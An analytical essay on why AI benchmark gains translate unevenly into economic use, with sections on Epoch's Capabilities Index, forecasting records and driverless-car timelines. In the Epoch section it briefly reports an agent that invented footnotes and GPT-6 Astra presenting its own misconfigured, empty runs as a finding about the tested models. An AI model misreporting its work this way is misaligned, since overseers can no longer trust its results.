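Trying the AI saves time only if *p* is greater than *r*/*H*. If an average Remote Labor Index project takes 28.9 hours and checking the AI's work takes one hour, the AI has to succeed at least 3.5% of the time. The best agent of October 2025 succeeded less often than that, so trying it would have wasted users' time on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, the expected time falls to 18 hours. A benchmark score can therefore rise for a while before the product becomes worth using, and that change can be quite sudden.

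The time spent checking and redoing a model's work can't explain the gap between GDPval scores and the savings firms see. If a task takes a person seven hours, the model succeeds 74% of the time and checking takes an hour, the expected time is 2.8 hours, including redoing the failures by hand. If GDPval's tasks were typical of office work, firms that used the best models should have noticed a large saving in time.

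Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmark tasks are not typical of real jobs. GPT-5.2 had matched experts on such tasks, yet the economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI says benchmark designers choose clean tasks with a clear end because they need to set and grade them repeatedly, while real jobs are full of messy tasks. To illustrate this, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents three tasks from the researcher's own work. On one, an agent built a working website for an economic model, but the model produced the wrong predictions. On another, an agent copied an article into a publishing tool but made up the footnotes.

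Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. If a model writes better podcast questions than the staff do, the job remains, but the staff spend the time they save on asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

Epoch AI later turned this into a regular test. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements the organisation sets for its employees. The unmet requirements could ruin a task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models. Hong and colleagues think these mistakes may be why the economic impact lags, since a person still has to find and fix each one.

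A month later, Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. This result understates what AI does at Epoch AI, because a test that removes solved tasks will keep showing that AI falls short. The team had dropped a chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that step.

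Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, put more weight on reliability. They cite Devin, a coding agent that did well on a software benchmark but performed unevenly when people tried it. They run organisations that evaluate AI products, so they have an interest in this view, and their examples are several generations old. However, Epoch AI's newer results are consistent with their view.

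Timing probably explains some of the puzzle too. Epoch AI called the effects muted only about two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and few firms reorganise their work that fast. Anthropic's quarterly growth rates imply that its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are little help in comparing such trends over several years, because they tend to become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 of them. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

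$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. The researchers estimate all three from the scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points and the second adds only ten, so progress that looks slow on this benchmark may be steady on the index.

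The index has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's published score can change without any change to the model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Fable 5.1 at 164 points, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) list it at 166 in the 23 October newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. New test results presumably changed the estimate.

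### Whether scores move together

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and Epoch AI finds that scores are highly correlated even across different subjects. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* show the same tendency on a small scale. OpenAI chose which tests to include, and the new model beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on almost every capability test with published scores for both. The gains varied widely, though. Scores rose from 22% to 65% on a test of scientific computing, but only from 73% to 74% on one of the software tests.

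Much of the correlation must come from time, since a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. The ranking of models released close together depends more on the field. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the correlation. Developers may work on every subject at once, for example by buying training data for each, or models may have a general ability, somewhat like the one that IQ tests are meant to measure in people. If the first explanation is right, a high index score is weak evidence of how well a deployed model will do a task for which nobody bought data, such as handling claims the way a particular small insurer does. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not named and that developers probably did not train them on, which is some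 evidence for a general ability.

The ECI seems to be better at ranking models on paid work than at showing how much of that work they can do. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI in October, and each completed about 21% of the Remote Labor Index. But GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval with its highest reasoning setting and only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. No one could have predicted both results from its ECI position alone.

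### Whether an index point is worth a certain amount of revenue

Epoch AI hopes to link the index to revenue. In its August essay, it wrote that "maybe a marginal frontier ECI point translates into revenue", but it gave no estimate.

Revenue growth per index point is easy to calculate but nearly worthless as a measure, because any two things that grew during the year would give some such ratio. The index rose 16 points from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-6 Astra about a year later, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over roughly the same period, which works out to 17% more revenue per point. This calculation also combines one company's revenue with another company's models.

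A better test would compare developers at the same time to see whether one that gains two points on its rivals also gains customers. User numbers suggest that the two are only weakly related. Mantell and Stewart wrote in October that Google's Gemini was closer to the leading models than at any time since February, so it had been further behind for most of the year. The Gemini app still gained about 350 million monthly users in the year to October. Google can promote the app on Android phones and in its search engine, which matters a great deal for people with simple tasks, such as rewriting an email.

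The best evidence that better models are worth more comes from experiments such as Merali's with translators. However, Merali compared models by training compute rather than benchmark scores, and did not measure what customers would pay. No study discussed here has shown that rising benchmark scores predict usage or revenue after accounting for the general upward trend.

### Employment across the economy

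National employment figures bear most closely on the job losses people fear, but they are also the least direct evidence about the models themselves. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

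Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising sharply in many countries, and employers often respond to higher rates by hiring fewer beginners.

These findings can all be true. A firm that stops replacing junior staff who leave hires fewer young people without dismissing anyone. The effect may differ between countries, and it would be hard to see in national totals. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 1% of all workers, a 19% fall in their employment would lower total employment by only about 0.2%.

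## How forecasts based on benchmarks and on deployment turned out

Forecasters who follow AI closely predicted several benchmark scores for 2025 quite well, but badly underestimated how much customers would spend on AI. The car industry instead overestimated deployment, promising driverless cars that arrived years late or not at all.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter, invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress, according to Epoch AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

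| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
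| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals that of a strong human solution. OpenAI's o3 model soon made two of the starting values out of date by raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%.

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, but the one for Cybench was nearly as far off as the one for revenue. Forecasters expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, which was 57% of the actual 47-point increase. For revenue, they expected 44% of the actual increase. The revenue error looks much larger partly because benchmark scores, unlike revenue, have an upper limit of 100%.

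Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they thought developers would avoid publishing high ones, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others underestimated them because they judged the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench, forecasters predicted scores that were too high because they expected developers to train hard for a benchmark that featured in so many product announcements. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, also overestimated SWE-bench scores. It forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

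Forecasters also started from a revenue figure that was too low. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December the three companies' true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, not 3.4-fold.

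The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same kind of error. In a review of her forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. But she had expected only about $17 billion in revenue, and she also suspected that the starting figure was too low.

### Why the revenue error was surprising

Cotra called her results the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. Patel has expressed a view close to the conventional one, that models become impressive as quickly as optimists expect but useful only as slowly as sceptics expect. The forecasters' underestimate of revenue counts against this view, especially because they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else.

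The revenue result is only one result, though, for three companies in one year. The forecasters overestimated the other social effect in the table, public concern about technology. Revenue also measures what customers pay rather than how much work AI takes over. In the autumn of 2025, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so customers were spending billions on systems that could rarely do a whole project alone. Forecasters may have correctly judged how far AI was from replacing workers but underestimated what people would pay for help with part of a job.

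The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced AI Digest's second survey, which covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion in 2026. Nobody can score the survey until the year ends, but Cotra's own forecasts for the end of 2026 can be checked provisionally. Her median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, up from 154, and the leading models had reached about 166 by October.

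Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue was $110 billion, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already $68 billion in the third quarter, after growing 47% that quarter. If it grew by 47% again in the fourth, Anthropic alone would reach $100 billion. Her revenue median therefore looks likely to be too low again, while her benchmark forecast looks close.

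### Driverless cars by 2020

Carmakers were much too optimistic about deployment. In 2013 Nissan said it would have commercially viable self-driving cars by 2020. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company that was developing its self-driving software. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in 2025, with employees in the cars.

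Since 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions by executives about driverless cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them had come due by the end of 2025 and that none of those had come true. Brooks judges strictly, and does not count Waymo's cars as fully driverless because people can advise them remotely. But the promises by Nissan, Ford and Tesla failed by any standard.

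These executives had reasons to be optimistic in public, since they needed investors, engineers and customers. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey had no product to sell, and they were predicting only a year ahead, while most of the carmakers were predicting several years ahead. The two records therefore don't show that deployment is always harder to predict than benchmark scores.

### Brooks's dated predictions

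On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. The table shows some of his predictions about driving.

| Event | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
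| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves about 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop wherever the passenger likes | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since 2024 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | No city has plans to do so |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well and had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. His record was much better than the executives'. But a prediction that something will not happen before a certain year is also correct if it never happens, so a pessimist can score well by choosing late dates. The informative cases are those in which the technology arrived before the predicted year or close to it.

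Brooks predicted that driverless taxis able to stop anywhere would arrive in 2032 or later. He acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like what he had predicted, but he did not count it as fulfilling the prediction. His reasons were that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door, and that remote staff help the cars. In January he wrote that robotaxis were believed to need human help every few miles, but Waymo's figures for California in the summer of 2026 work out to about once every 200 miles.

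In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He also changed the standard, agreeing to count taxis that get remote help to make the prediction easier to refute. If he applied that rule to the 2032 prediction, only the imperfect stopping places would keep it from being wrong.

Waymo still looks unlikely to reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. Brooks argued that it could not go from doubling its number of cities in 2026 to multiplying it by five in 2027. Waymo has since grown faster than he expected, from five cities to about 15 by late October. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company also plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000. But to reach 50 cities, it would have to add about 35 large ones in 14 months, and many of the new cars will probably go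 to cities it already serves.

### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts by 352 machine learning researchers surveyed in May and June 2016. For each milestone, it gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecasts put the chance of AI reaching it at 50%.

| Milestone | 50% date | Position in late 2026 |
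|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Met for much written text in major languages |
| Transcribing speech | about 2024 | Met on some tests, unclear for noisy speech with varied accents |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |

The forecast date for translation was good if AI has to match bilingual people who are not trained translators. Microsoft's system already beat such people on Chinese news in 2018. The forecast looks less accurate if AI has to match careful professionals in every kind of text, because people still did better on speech and in several languages in WMT's latest competitions.

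The forecast about transcription is harder to score. The 2017 result on telephone calls came well before the forecast date, but those recordings were clear and most of the speakers were American. Scoring the forecast would require a recent test in which people and software transcribe the same noisy recordings of speakers with a wide range of accents.

For truck driving, the survey asked when machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who had studied in Asia or North America put the date at 2026 or 2027, and those who had studied in Europe put it at 2029. Because the question was about when such machines could be built, not how widely they would be used, a shortage of driverless trucks on the road would not by itself prove the forecast wrong. But nobody has shown such a machine on public roads. Aurora's short driverless runs in Texas covered far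 less distance than is needed to compare its safety with that of human drivers.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when the question was about every occupation, the estimate rose to 122 years. The two questions are logically very similar, so most of the 77-year gap must come from how people think about tasks and jobs. Researchers who imagine a job may think of more obstacles than those who imagine a list of tasks, even though both questions are about what is technically possible.

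Some of the individual estimates also come from only a few people. Grace and colleagues asked at least 24 respondents about each milestone, but in a later study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), some rows of the milestone tables come from a single researcher, including one for transcribing speech.

### Waymo's million rides a week

A company with a working product can forecast deployment by extending its own growth. In December 2025, Waymo announced in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. That target was roughly in line with its recent growth. Waymo had more than tripled its yearly rides in 2025, to 15 million. If weekly rides had kept tripling each year from the 400,000 it reported in February 2026, they would have reached about 1.1 million by the end of December.

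Waymo was giving "more than half a million" rides a week in mid-November (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The true number may be somewhat higher, since companies like round figures. FutureSearch (2026), which uses AI to make forecasts, expects Waymo to report about 650,000 weekly rides when its parent company next reports results, and gives a 90% chance that the figure will be below 880,000. Waymo will almost certainly miss its target, probably by a third or more.

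Regulatory action accounts for part of the shortfall. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California barred the company from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

But growth had slowed well before the ban. Hubbard puts Waymo's California rides at about 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above April's peak. An earlier freeway pause, which ended gradually from late July, may still have lowered the September figure slightly. Waymo's miss was still small compared with those of the early 2020s. The company was right that it would grow but wrong about how fast, whereas Tesla had no robotaxi service in the year for which Musk had predicted a million cars.

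### How long each application took

The table gives one reasonable set of dates for each application. A negative number in the last column means large-scale use came before the test result.

| | Milestone on a test | First commercial or official use | Large-scale use | Years from test to large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2018, Chinese news | 1970s, government documents and weather bulletins | 2006, Google Translate | −12 |
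| Speech recognition | 2017, Switchboard | 1980s, a toy doll | 2011, phone assistants | −6 |
| Face recognition | 2014, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 1990s, identity checks | 2010s, photo tagging and phone unlocking | about 0 |
| Driving | 2007, DARPA Urban Challenge | 2020, Waymo | 2025, robotaxis in several cities | +18 |

Hundreds of millions of people used machine translation and speech recognition before anyone could credibly claim that these systems matched human performance. The systems were still useful because a clumsy translation is often good enough, and someone who asks a phone for the weather can repeat the question if it mishears.

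Almost every date in the table is open to dispute. Later tests overturned the 2018 translation claim. A safer choice would be 2025, when machines beat agency translations in most of the language pairs that people rated. The 2014 face recognition test was easy, and a harder comparison with forensic examiners used software from 2017. Commercial driving could be dated to 2008, when Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks in its mines. Calling robotaxis large-scale is also generous, since Waymo drives about one in every 14,000 American miles.

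The driving milestone, the Urban Challenge, is the most doubtful because it did not involve parity with human drivers. It was a contest for driverless vehicles on the streets of a disused air base, organised by the US military's research agency. A fairer equivalent might be the peer-reviewed study of 2025 that found far fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Using that study would reduce the lag from 18 years to zero. This would make sense because regulators and passengers would hardly accept large numbers of cars that crashed more often than people do.

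Ranking the applications by the time from first commercial use to large-scale use gives a very different order. That took about 30 years for translation, 25 for speech recognition and perhaps 20 for face recognition, but only five for robotaxis. The slow years for driving came during development, before commercial use, whereas the other three were on the market for years as poor products that a few customers found useful.

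In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks proposes that software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a solid product to mass use, that hardware takes longer, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. Translation and speech recognition fit this pattern well. Brooks dates self-driving cars from 1987, when he attended a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway near Munich. He considers their current scale tiny, so by his dating the lag is already nearly 40 years.

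Chatbots don't fit the rule, because generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different. His warning is fair for the economy as a whole, where large effects may still take decades, but it doesn't explain how chatbots gained so many users so quickly.

### Why driving took longer

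The most obvious difference between translation software and driverless cars is how much harm an error can do. Developers of translation software could release a poor version, watch how people used it and improve it. A driverless car with a similar failure rate would kill people, so its developers had to make most of their improvements before they had any customers.

Rare cases matter more in driving for the same reason. Brooks describes a delivery outside his house on a steep San Francisco street in November 2025. A nine-foot load stuck out from the back of a lorry, and an empty Waymo coming down the hill tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in its way until it stopped trying. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. A translation app also fails on some sentences, but its user can usually just try different words.

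Fixing a rare case can also take more than one attempt. Waymo halted freeway rides in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and it changed its software, but its cars drove into another closed zone in November.

Hardware also held back driverless cars. Google could offer translation to anyone with a web browser, and Apple could add speech recognition to a phone that people were buying anyway. Waymo has to buy, equip, clean and charge every car, and it raised $5 billion of debt in October, partly to pay for its new fleet. Chatbots, like translation and speech recognition, reached customers through devices they already owned. This difference may also help explain why forecasters underestimated AI revenue and overestimated driverless cars.

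The effect of regulation is harder to separate from the effect of how much harm an error can do, because regulators are strictest where mistakes can kill. Face recognition provides some evidence that law has its own effect, because some American cities banned their police from using the kind of software that spread quickly in China.

Comparing uses of one technology is more informative than comparing the four applications, because driving differs from the others in all these respects at once. Driverless trucks were working in Australian mines 12 years before driverless taxis carried passengers near Phoenix. Mines are much more controlled than city streets, so the setting can apparently change the lag by a decade or more, even for nominally the same task.

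Four cases can't support a general figure for the lag between a test result and large-scale use. The estimates range from −12 to +18 years, and the estimate for driving alone shifts by 18 years depending on the milestone chosen. All four technologies also eventually found many users. Because technologies that did well on tests but never found a market have no end date, the table omits them, which makes deployment look faster and more certain than it is.
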